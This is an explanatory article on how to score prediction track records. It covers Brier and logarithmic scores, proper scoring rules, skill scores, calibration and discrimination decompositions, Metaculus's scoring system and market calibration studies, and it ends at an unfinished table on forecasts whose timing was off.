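# Scoring prediction track records: Brier scores, calibration, and forecasts that were right in substance but wrong in timing

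## How is a single probability forecast scored?

A track record is a list of someone's past predictions and their outcomes. People use track records to decide whose predictions to believe and to compare forecasters. Doing either fairly requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a prediction and its outcome into a number. Meteorologists developed the first scoring rules to describe how well their forecasts performed. Economists, psychologists and the organisers of public forecasting tournaments later adopted them (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

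The simplest case is one event that either happens or does not. To be scored, a prediction needs an event, a deadline, a probability, and a rule for resolving the question, meaning deciding whether the event occurred. Without a deadline, the prediction could never fail, because the event might still happen later. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives an example from early 2021, in which two friends predict whether the United States will administer 100 million COVID-19 vaccine doses in the first 100 days of Joe Biden's presidency. One gives a 60% chance and the other gives 90%. The example includes the event, deadline, and probabilities but not the rule for resolving the question. That rule would have to specify whose count to use and whether to include a dose given on day 100 but reported on day 103.

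### Why counting hits is not enough

The obvious way to grade the two friends, by whether each was on the right side of 50%, ignores how confident they were. If the doses arrive in time, both score a hit, even though one was nearly sure and the other was close to undecided. A forecast of 51% would earn the same hit as one of 99%. If the doses do not arrive, both score a miss, and the friend who was nearly sure gets no extra penalty.

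Counting hits also gives high scores to people who pick easy questions. In a classic example, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the figures. Finley made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

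Finley's forecasts were informative. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so a tornado was about thirty times more likely when he forecast one than when he didn't. Yet if we simply count correct forecasts, he scores lower than someone who always predicts no tornado, because tornadoes are so rare that this prediction is almost always right.

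### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard remedy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and that forecasters had learned to game whatever system graded them. It was often easier to study how different forecasts would affect the grade than to study the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought.

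The score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. For a record of N predictions it is the average of those squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o the outcome. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. In the vaccine example, success would cost the confident friend 0.01 and the cautious one 0.16. Failure would cost them 0.81 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark to keep in mind, though a poor one for rare events.

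Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so an 80% forecast of rain also counts as a 20% forecast of no rain. If it rains, each squared gap is 0.04, for a total of 0.08. For yes/no events, the original formula always gives double the score of the formula above, and its scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The quickest way to tell which scale is in use is to find the score for a constant 50% forecast, which is 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.50 on Brier's. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than always forecasting 50% on the shorter scale, but clearly better on Brier's.

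The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some staff objected at first. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

### Why honest reporting pays

Squaring the gap looks like a fussy detail. It is what makes the score work, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, which may or may not equal p. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability p and costs (1 − q)², or fails with probability 1 − p and costs q². The expected score is

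p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), depends only on the forecaster's belief, so the choice of q doesn't affect it. The first term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected Brier score by reporting p. If p is 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for a report of 80%, 0.17 for 90%, 0.20 for 100%, and 0.25 for 50%.

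Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish proper scoring rules from strictly proper ones. A rule is proper if no other report scores better on average than the forecaster's honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Hit counting is proper but not strictly so. A forecaster who believes 80% expects the same score from reporting 99%, so the report shows only which side of 50% the forecaster is on.

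Removing the square causes a worse problem because it rewards exaggeration. A linear score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so an 80% forecast receives a penalty of 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at 0% or 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasters who believe the event is more likely than not minimize their expected penalty by reporting 100%, and those who believe the opposite do so by reporting 0%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

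The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus illustrates the same fault with a die. A forecaster gives the chance of rolling a six and earns points equal to the probability placed on whatever happens. The honest answer, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while 5% earns 0.80. Ranking a site's users this way would encourage them to claim certainty, and those who gave honest probabilities would be near the bottom.

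Under a proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may still be poor. This also assumes that they want the best average score, and prizes can change that goal. A bonus for passing some threshold, or a single prize for first place, rewards a lucky gamble more than a good average. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes this effect in football prediction tournaments at the University of York's mathematics department. Players in second or third place near the end do better to exaggerate their probabilities, since an honest forecast will probably leave them where they are. MacKay, leading the first tournament with a few games to go, gave more cautious probabilities than his own calculations supported, to protect his lead. His remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match.

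### The logarithmic score

Infinitely many proper rules exist. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to I. J. Good in 1952. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event occurs and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for the Brier score. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest.

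The two rules part company over confident errors.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen already has nearly the worst possible score, and saying 99.9% instead adds less than 0.02 to the penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the same change lowers the score by another 2.3 points if the forecast is wrong and raises it by 0.009 if it is right. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

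MacKay compares how the two scores penalize a small error. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for misjudging a probability by a given amount, wherever the true value lies, while the logarithmic score gives a far higher one near 0 and 1. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The error adds 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss, the same as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. But it adds nearly ninety times as much to the expected logarithmic loss in the first case as in the second. The logarithmic score therefore suits flood insurers better, because understating a risk tenfold matters far more to them than saying 50.9% instead of 50%.

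Defenders of the logarithmic score also argue from betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on a coin, which amounts to a forecast of 50%, and a gambler knows that the true chance of heads is 70%. Under the Kelly betting rule, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes 40% of his bank on heads. Heads then multiplies the bank by 1.4, which is 0.7/0.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6, which is 0.3/0.5. The logarithm of the multiplier is therefore the gambler's logarithmic score minus the bookmaker's. The score's infinite penalty corresponds to bankruptcy, because a gambler who is certain of heads stakes the whole bank and loses it if the coin lands tails.

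*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) gives another reason to use the logarithmic score when judging between experts, which is that no other scoring rule agrees with how a judge should weigh the evidence. If one forecaster gave 80% to an event that happened and another gave 40%, the evidence favours the first by two to one, and a judge who began undecided between them should move by that ratio. The difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the same ratio, so adding up these differences over many questions is equivalent to multiplying the ratios together.

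When a question has three or more possible answers, the logarithmic score has a further advantage, because it depends only on the probability given to the answer that came true. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match. One player had given a Brazil win 55%, a draw 45% and a loss 0%, while another had given them 50%, 30% and 20%. The second player gets the better Brier score despite giving the win a lower probability, because the first put all the remaining probability on one wrong result. This cannot happen on a single yes/no question, where the two rules always rank forecasters in the same order.

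The main argument for the Brier score is that it limits the effect of a single bad forecast. Its penalty never exceeds 1, whereas one mistaken forecast of 0%, perhaps a typo, can determine the logarithmic average for a record of hundreds of sensible forecasts. The Brier score is also symmetric: forecasting 40% when the true probability is 30% raises the average penalty by as much as forecasting 30% when the true probability is 40%. Bickel notes that no other proper rule for yes/no events has this symmetry. The Brier score can also be split into separate measures of calibration and discrimination, which is a large part of why people still use it.

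The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two forecasters over a whole record. Suppose each forecasts ten events, nine of which happen, and one says 99% every time while the other says 70%. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (−0.441 against −0.470, where higher is better), because a single miss at 99% outweighs nine small gains. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can disagree about two imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, and that the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

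In practice, the Brier and logarithmic rules often give similar results. Bickel re-scored five years of Stanford exams in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers, and found a correlation of 0.991 between the students' ranks under the two rules. Agreement is probably lower elsewhere, because these students knew they would be scored by the logarithmic rule and so had good reason to avoid probabilities near zero. Either rule is adequate for a record with mostly probabilities between 10% and 90%. If the record depends mainly on forecasts of rare disasters, the logarithmic score distinguishes between forecasts that the Brier score treats as nearly equal.

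### Skill scores and base rates

Neither rule by itself solves the problem with Finley's tornado forecasts, because a forecaster can still get a very good Brier score by answering questions whose answers everybody knows. The score needs to be compared with that of someone who has no special insight, usually a forecaster who always states the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen in a period of the given length. If something has a 10% chance of happening in any one year, its base rate is 10% for a one-year question and about 41% for a five-year one, so moving a deadline changes what an uninformed forecaster should say.

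A skill score measures the improvement over such a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and the baseline gets 0. A negative score means that the forecaster would have done better by always forecasting the base rate. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. Forecasting a long-run rain frequency of 20% every time would have scored 0.44, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.44, or 0.57. Halving both numbers to convert them to the 0-to-1 scale leaves the ratio unchanged.

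If Finley's tornado forecasts are read as certainties, 100% or 0%, his 95 errors in 2,803 forecasts give a Brier score of 0.034. Forecasting the observed tornado frequency of 1.8% every time would score 0.018, so Finley's skill score is about −0.9. If he had instead said 28% wherever he expected tornadoes and 0.9% everywhere else, his skill score would be +0.14. This reconstruction is generous, because those percentages are the frequencies that were later observed. Both versions express the same knowledge, but only the yes-or-no version scores worse than the baseline.

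Gilbert had made a similar correction in 1884. He calculated that chance alone would have produced about two of Finley's 28 successful tornado forecasts, subtracted them, and got a success ratio of 0.216 instead of 96.6%. Murphy notes that Gilbert already called what remained "skill".

The judge should fix the baseline in advance. If the base rate comes from the events being scored, the divisor in the formula depends on the outcomes. The same error then counts more in some records than in others, and forecasters can gain a little by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the Brier skill score stays proper when the base rate comes from other data, but not when it comes from the sample. Gneiting and Raftery, following work by Allan Murphy in 1973, add that this gain fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but the problem is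 worth avoiding in a record of a dozen predictions.

Skill scores do not make all records comparable, though people often use them that way. A forecaster who always states the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. Skill scores divide by those figures, so a forecaster with no skill gets zero in either town, but the same difference in Brier scores becomes a much larger difference in skill scores in the dry town. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. The safe comparison is between people who answered the same questions.

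### How Metaculus scores its forecasters

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier rule. Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic rule and limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no score can be minus infinity. Raw logarithmic scores are never positive, which users found unintuitive, so Metaculus publishes two adjusted versions.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. The formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* subtracts the logarithmic score of the baseline from that of the forecast, multiplies by 100 and divides by a scaling constant. For yes/no questions, the baseline is 50% and the constant is set so that a perfect forecast scores +100. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect a score of +28 from forecasting 80%, +21 from forecasting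 90%, and −34 from forecasting 99%.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with 50%, not with the event's base rate. For a type of event that happens 2% of the time, a user who always enters 2% averages about +86 without knowing anything about the particular case. A high average Baseline score may therefore reflect the choice of questions as much as the forecaster's skill.

The Peer score deals with this by comparing people on the same question. It is the average difference between one user's logarithmic score and each of the others', times 100. If three users say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, they receive about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on any question sum to zero, so users don't gain points just because a question is easy. An older Metaculus score measured users against the crowd's median forecast, which is hard to beat. Metaculus also disliked that improving how it combined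 the crowd's forecasts would have lowered everyone's scores. A Peer score still depends on who else is forecasting, so +10 among experts is a different achievement from +10 among beginners.

Both scores are averages over the life of the question. On a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes, a user might make no forecast on the first day (a Baseline score of 0), then forecast 40% on the second (−32), 70% on the third and fourth (+49 each) and 80% on the fifth (+68). The user's average Baseline score is +27. If the event happens early, the remaining days count as zero. Without this rule, users could game questions that can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. They could enter a very high probability at first and lower it later.

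Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores since March 2024, and it divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also makes the reward nonlinear, which MacKay warns about. Metaculus calls this arrangement "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

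## How are calibration and discrimination told apart?

Two commentators can get the same Brier score with very different forecasts. Suppose both answer the same 200 yes/no questions, and half of the events happen. A says 50% every time. B says 100% for 100 of the events, and 75 of them happen. B says 0% for the other 100, and 25 of them happen. A scores 0.25 on every question. B scores 0 on 150 questions and 1 on the other 50, which also averages 0.25.

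A's forecasts are well calibrated, because half of the events given 50% happened, but a listener learns nothing from them about which half. B's forecasts are badly calibrated, but they separate the questions where the event usually happens from those where it usually doesn't. This ability is called discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the Brier score that measures calibration and discrimination separately.

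### Murphy's decomposition

Start by grouping the record so that all forecasts in a group have the same stated probability. Group k holds n_k forecasts of probability f_k, and a fraction r_k of its events happened. Over the whole record of N forecasts, a fraction r happened. The average penalty in group k is

r_k(1 − f_k)² + (1 − r_k)f_k² = (f_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k).

The algebra is the same as in the argument for honest reporting, except that an observed frequency replaces the forecaster's belief. The squared gap is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from the group's actual frequency. The remaining term, r_k(1 − r_k), is the penalty the forecaster would have received even by stating that frequency. It is zero if all or none of the group's events happened and 0.25 if half did.

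Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, traces this two-part split to F. Sanders in 1963. Murphy went on to divide the remainder. The average of r_k over all forecasts is r, and the average of r_k² is r² plus the average squared distance of the groups' frequencies from r. So the remainder averages r(1 − r) minus that squared distance, and

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

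where

- miscalibration = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − r_k)²
- discrimination = (1/N) Σ n_k(r_k − r)²
- uncertainty = r(1 − r)

Miscalibration is zero when every stated probability matches the frequency of the events that received it. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a higher value means worse calibration. Discrimination grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency, and it is subtracted, so more discrimination lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answered the same questions. It equals the Brier score of someone who states the record's overall frequency every time.

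| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B, 100% or 0% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B restated as 75% or 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Finley, 100% or 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0339 |
| Finley restated as 28% or 0.9% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0153 |

B's forecasts of 100% came true 75% of the time, and B's forecasts of 0% came true 25% of the time. Both forecasts missed the observed frequency by 0.25, so B's calibration error is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. The observed frequencies also differ from the overall rate of 50% by 0.25, so B's discrimination is 0.0625 too, and the two cancel in the Brier score.

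If the baseline is the record's own overall frequency, the skill score equals discrimination minus miscalibration, all divided by uncertainty, so a forecaster beats that baseline only when discrimination exceeds miscalibration. Finley's miscalibration was about seven times his discrimination, so his yes-or-no forecasts did worse than the base rate even though they contained real information.

### Whom to listen to

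A listener who knows B's record can correct B's forecasts by treating "certain" as 75% and "impossible" as 25%, which lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.1875. A's forecasts can't be improved this way because A says 50% for every question. Any replacement would apply to all 200 questions and make the score worse.

So anyone who can look up the record should prefer B. Miscalibration is a fault in how a forecaster uses numbers, and others can correct for it. Poor discrimination means the forecaster lacks information or hides it, and the listener can't recover that information by adjusting the numbers.

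B is the more useful adviser to someone who knows how to correct B's forecasts, but possibly a dangerous one to anyone else. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an event happens, and B calls the event certain when its probability is actually 75%. If the ticket costs 90 cents, a listener who believes B buys it and loses 15 cents on average, while a listener who believes A declines. If it costs 60 cents, a listener who has corrected B's forecast to 75% buys it and gains 15 cents on average, while A's listener declines and misses that gain.

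Restating B's forecasts at 75% also assumes that B will keep forecasting in the same way and equally well. The 75% comes from the same 200 questions used to score the restated forecasts, so the score of 0.1875 relies on hindsight, and the next 200 questions may be harder. B might also see the record and become less confident, and a listener who kept discounting B's forecasts would then be correcting for overconfidence that B had already corrected.

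### Calibration without knowledge

Good calibration is much easier to achieve than people often assume when they treat it as the mark of a good forecaster. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. These forecasts have no discrimination, because they are the same on wet days and dry days.

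Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives an example from sport. In a sport without draws, every match has one winner and one loser, so a market that gave each team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about which team would win. A second market that gave one team a 100% chance in each match, and was wrong in only 1% of matches, would be less well calibrated, so ranking by calibration alone would place it below the first. By Murphy's formula, its miscalibration would be 0.0001 and its discrimination 0.24, for a Brier score of 0.01 against the first market's 0.25.

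A forecaster can also improve calibration by padding the record. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to each of 30 events, and only 18 of them (60%) happened. If the forecaster adds ten events that are sure to happen and gives each of them 70% too, the total becomes 28 out of 40, or exactly 70%, and a judge who looks only at calibration would see an improvement. A proper score such as the Brier score discourages this, because each sure event adds 0.09 to the total penalty when forecast at 70%, while an honest forecast of 100% would add nothing.

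Forecasters can only repeat the base rate if they know it. A weather forecaster can look it up, but a commentator who predicts a mixture of wars, elections and company mergers usually has no base rate to look up. Good calibration on such a mixture is at least some evidence of judgment, since many people would be overconfident.

### Calibration charts and their bins

The usual way to check calibration is to plot observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis. Each dot represents a group of forecasts, and if the record is perfectly calibrated, every dot falls on the diagonal. A dot below the diagonal means the events happened less often than the forecaster predicted. An overconfident forecaster's dots form a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

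A's chart has a single dot, at 50% on both axes. B's has two, one at a stated 0% and an observed 25%, the other at a stated 100% and an observed 75%. With a horizontal line added at the overall frequency, the chart also shows discrimination. Murphy's miscalibration is the average squared vertical distance of the dots from the diagonal, and his discrimination is their average squared vertical distance from the horizontal line. Both averages weight each dot by its number of forecasts. A dot on the horizontal line adds nothing to discrimination, however many forecasts it holds.

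Forecasters use many different probabilities, so most charts group neighbouring ones into bins. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* plots one crowd's record twice, first with a dot for every whole percentage and then with a dot for every five-point bin. The area of each dot shows how many forecasts it contains. The wider bins smooth out noise, because a group of only a few forecasts can fall far from the diagonal by luck. But the five-point width isn't derived from the data.

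The choice of bins can change whether a forecaster looks calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 62% on 100 questions, of which 50 happen, and 68% on another 100, of which 80 happen. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average forecast of 65% and an observed frequency of 65%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Splitting the bin at 65% shows that the 62% forecasts were 12 percentage points too high and the 68% forecasts 12 points too low. Murphy's terms also no longer add up to the Brier score when a bin mixes different probabilities. With the single bin they sum to 0.2275, but the actual Brier score is 0.2194.

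Very narrow bins cause a different problem. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each bin contains only one event, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Discrimination then equals uncertainty, the highest value it can have, and miscalibration equals the entire Brier score, whether the forecasts were good or terrible.

### Isotonic regression in place of bins

In 2021, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a way around this called CORP. It replaces hand-chosen bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best relabelling of the forecasts in which a higher stated probability never gets a lower relabelled one. The procedure starts with a separate group for each stated probability, in ascending order. Whenever a group has a higher observed frequency than the next group up, the procedure merges the two and uses their joint frequency. It repeats this until the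 frequency never falls from one group to the next.

Here is an example with 50 forecasts, ten at each of five probabilities.

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened, out of ten | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Relabelled probability | 10% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

Only two groups are out of order. The events given 30% happened more often than those given 40%, so the method merges the two groups and relabels both as 30%.

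*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) calculates the three terms from the relabelled forecasts. Miscalibration is the amount by which relabelling lowers the score. Discrimination is the amount by which the relabelled forecasts beat a constant forecast of the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast. In the example, the original forecasts score 0.186, the relabelled ones 0.176 and a constant 44% forecast 0.246, so miscalibration is 0.010, discrimination is 0.070 and uncertainty is 0.246. Grouping by exact probability would have given a miscalibration of 0.014 and a discrimination of 0.074, because that method counts the reversal between 30% and 40% as knowledge the forecaster had.

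*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also states Murphy's identity for this kind of relabelling, so there is no leftover like the one wide bins produce. Resin's definitions work for any proper score, including the logarithmic score, and two people analysing the same record will get the same answer.

The condition that relabelling must preserve order matters most for a forecaster who gets everything backwards. Someone who gives 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't has the highest possible discrimination under Murphy's formula, because the events in one group always happen and those in the other never do. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, which gives a discrimination of zero. Murphy's result is right if the listener knows to reverse every forecast, but the isotonic result is more sensible for most purposes.

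Isotonic regression fits its adjusted probabilities to the same record it is used to assess, so the adjustment can never make the score on that record worse. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore usually show a little miscalibration, and more of it in a short record.

Resin's case study shows that pursuing calibration alone can make forecasts worse. It re-examines a result by Gupta and Ramdas on image classifiers, programs that give a probability to each possible label for a picture. Gupta and Ramdas favoured a method that sorted each label's probabilities into bins and replaced every probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without rescaling the results to add up to 100%. On a set of pictures with ten labels, averaged over seven classifiers, this cut miscalibration to a seventh of its former value. But it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share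 of pictures with the wrong top label from 4.9% to 11.0%. With a hundred labels, that share rose from 22.5% to 51.7%.

Binning had assigned the same value to probabilities that used to differ, which discarded information about which label was more likely. A smoothed form of isotonic regression, with rescaling, did better on the ten-label set. It removed about a quarter of the miscalibration, left discrimination intact and slightly improved the Brier score. Gupta and Ramdas had judged the methods by calibration error alone, and binning ranked first on that measure despite the information it lost.

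### Yates's covariance form

J. Frank Yates, a psychologist, published a different split in 1982 that needs no groups of any kind. It uses only averages, variances and the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

Brier score = Var(F) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(F, Y) + (mean F − mean Y)².

F stands for the forecasts and Y for the outcomes. Var(Y) is Murphy's uncertainty. The last term, which statisticians call calibration-in-the-large, compares the average stated probability with the overall frequency of the events. This test is quick but weak. B passes it perfectly because B's average forecast was 50% and half of the events happened.

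The variance of the forecasts is harder to interpret. It adds to the score, so Yates advised forecasters to keep it small. He had to qualify that advice because giving the same forecast every time, as A does, reduces the variance to zero but also makes the covariance zero.

Vieira rearranges the formula to remove this awkwardness. Writing σ for a standard deviation, the square root of a variance, he gets

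Brier score = (σ_F − σ_Y)² + 2(σ_Fσ_Y − Cov(F, Y)) + (mean F − mean Y)².

None of these terms can be negative, so each counts as a separate loss. They measure the mismatch between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes, the shortfall from perfect correlation, and the bias in the average forecast. All of A's 0.25 comes from the mismatch in spread, since A's forecasts never vary. All of B's comes from imperfect correlation, because forecasts of 0% and 100% vary exactly as much as outcomes of 0 and 1.

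Vieira concludes that forecasters should match the spread of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible. Perfect forecasts do both, but this is poor advice for anyone whose forecasts are imperfect. For a fixed correlation ρ, the score is lowest when the forecasts' standard deviation is ρσ_Y, which is smaller than that of the outcomes whenever ρ is below 1. B's correlation is 0.5, so the best spread is half that of the outcomes, which B can get by restating the forecasts as 75% and 25%. This creates a mismatch in spread of 0.0625 but halves the correlation loss to 0.125, for a total of 0.1875.

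Authors use "discrimination" for different quantities, so published figures may not be comparable. Vieira uses it for a measure based on the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. This measure falls from 0.0625 to 0.0156 when B switches to 75% and 25%, although B still sorts the questions in the same way. Murphy's term stays at 0.0625. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and B's switch doesn't change it because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

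### Recalibrating a crowd

Unlike B's forecasts, which needed pulling towards the middle, the average of many people's forecasts often needs pushing away from it. Suppose ten people have each seen a different piece of weak evidence for an event, and each says 70%. Together they have much more evidence than any one of them, so the probability should be above 70%, but their average is still 70%.

Peker and Wilkening (2022) describe the usual remedy of pushing the average away from 50%. One simple formula replaces p with p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84% and 30% into about 16%. They warn that this can do harm when the forecasters share a prior that isn't 50%. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time and the crowd says 30%. The crowd has evidence in favour of the event, so the correction should raise the number, but pushing away from 50% lowers it. Peker and Wilkening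 instead estimate the shared prior, using each person's guess of the others' average forecast, and push away from that.

### One million market forecasts

Whether crowds need such correction depends partly on how well calibrated they already are. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined crowds' calibration in a study that PNAS published in 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. They collected about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and costs 70 cents implies a forecast of 70%. The questions covered twelve domains, and the forecasts were made anywhere from hours to years in advance.

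Overall calibration was very good. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time across the platforms and in many of the domains, according to the published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). Finer analysis, also described in the abstract, found systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas". According to an Israeli news report on the study, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), these areas were military conflict, international relations and technology, where the platforms' probabilities for related events were too high, and elections, where they were too low.

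Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled chart, as they did in the 60% to 70% bin. If conflicts priced at 70% happened 60% of the time and election events priced at 70% happened 80% of the time, a chart pooling equal numbers of each would put the dot on the diagonal. These percentages are invented, but the directions of the errors match the study's findings. Someone deciding whether to trust a market's price on a war should look at the record for wars.

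The study's results by time horizon separate calibration from discrimination most clearly. NEWSru.co.il reports that prices were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to arrive. Accuracy kept improving as the event approached, mainly because traders got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which is discrimination in Murphy's terms.

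The preprint's conclusion from the early calibration, that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed", goes too far. A market whose prices reflected only the base rates would also be well calibrated from the start, so early calibration alone doesn't show that anyone knew much about the particular events. Showing that would require early discrimination. The published abstract claims only that the platforms' forecasts contain meaningful information about real-world uncertainty.

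Decker objected to the study on these grounds and compared Brier scores instead. The markets consistently beat the other forecasts he tried, except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitical questions, they also beat ViEWS, a system for forecasting combat deaths. His comparison is better evidence that market prices contain information, because the forecasts he compared them with were also informed.

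A crowd's combined forecast can be well calibrated even when its members' forecasts are not. Suppose 70% of the events in some group happen, and one member gives each event a 90% chance while another gives each 50%. Their average of 70% is perfectly calibrated, though both members are off by 20 points. In a market, whoever trades most has the most influence on the price. In Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors attribute the site's accuracy to about 3% of its traders, while the majority in effect pay for it with their losses.

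Having an account on a well-calibrated platform is therefore no evidence of skill. Even an excellent Brier score may show little about a member's skill, because anyone can match the market's calibration and discrimination by submitting the current market price as their forecast on every question. A fairer test compares each forecast with the price when the member made it.

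## How should a forecast be scored if the event came at a different time?

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that something will happen by the end of 2025. If it happens on 31 December, the Brier score is 0.04. If it happens on 1 January 2026, the score is 0.64, the same as if it never happens. The first day of delay therefore worsens the score by 0.60, and further delay has no effect.

The score of 0.64 is correct for the question asked, because the event did not happen by the end of 2025. But a judge usually wants to know whether the forecaster saw the event coming, and a single deadline is a poor guide to that. A better guide is a deadline ladder, a set of probabilities that the event will have happened by each of several dates. The table shows three forecasters' ladders for an event that happens in early 2026, with the Brier score for each deadline after the probability.

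| Deadline (end of year) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
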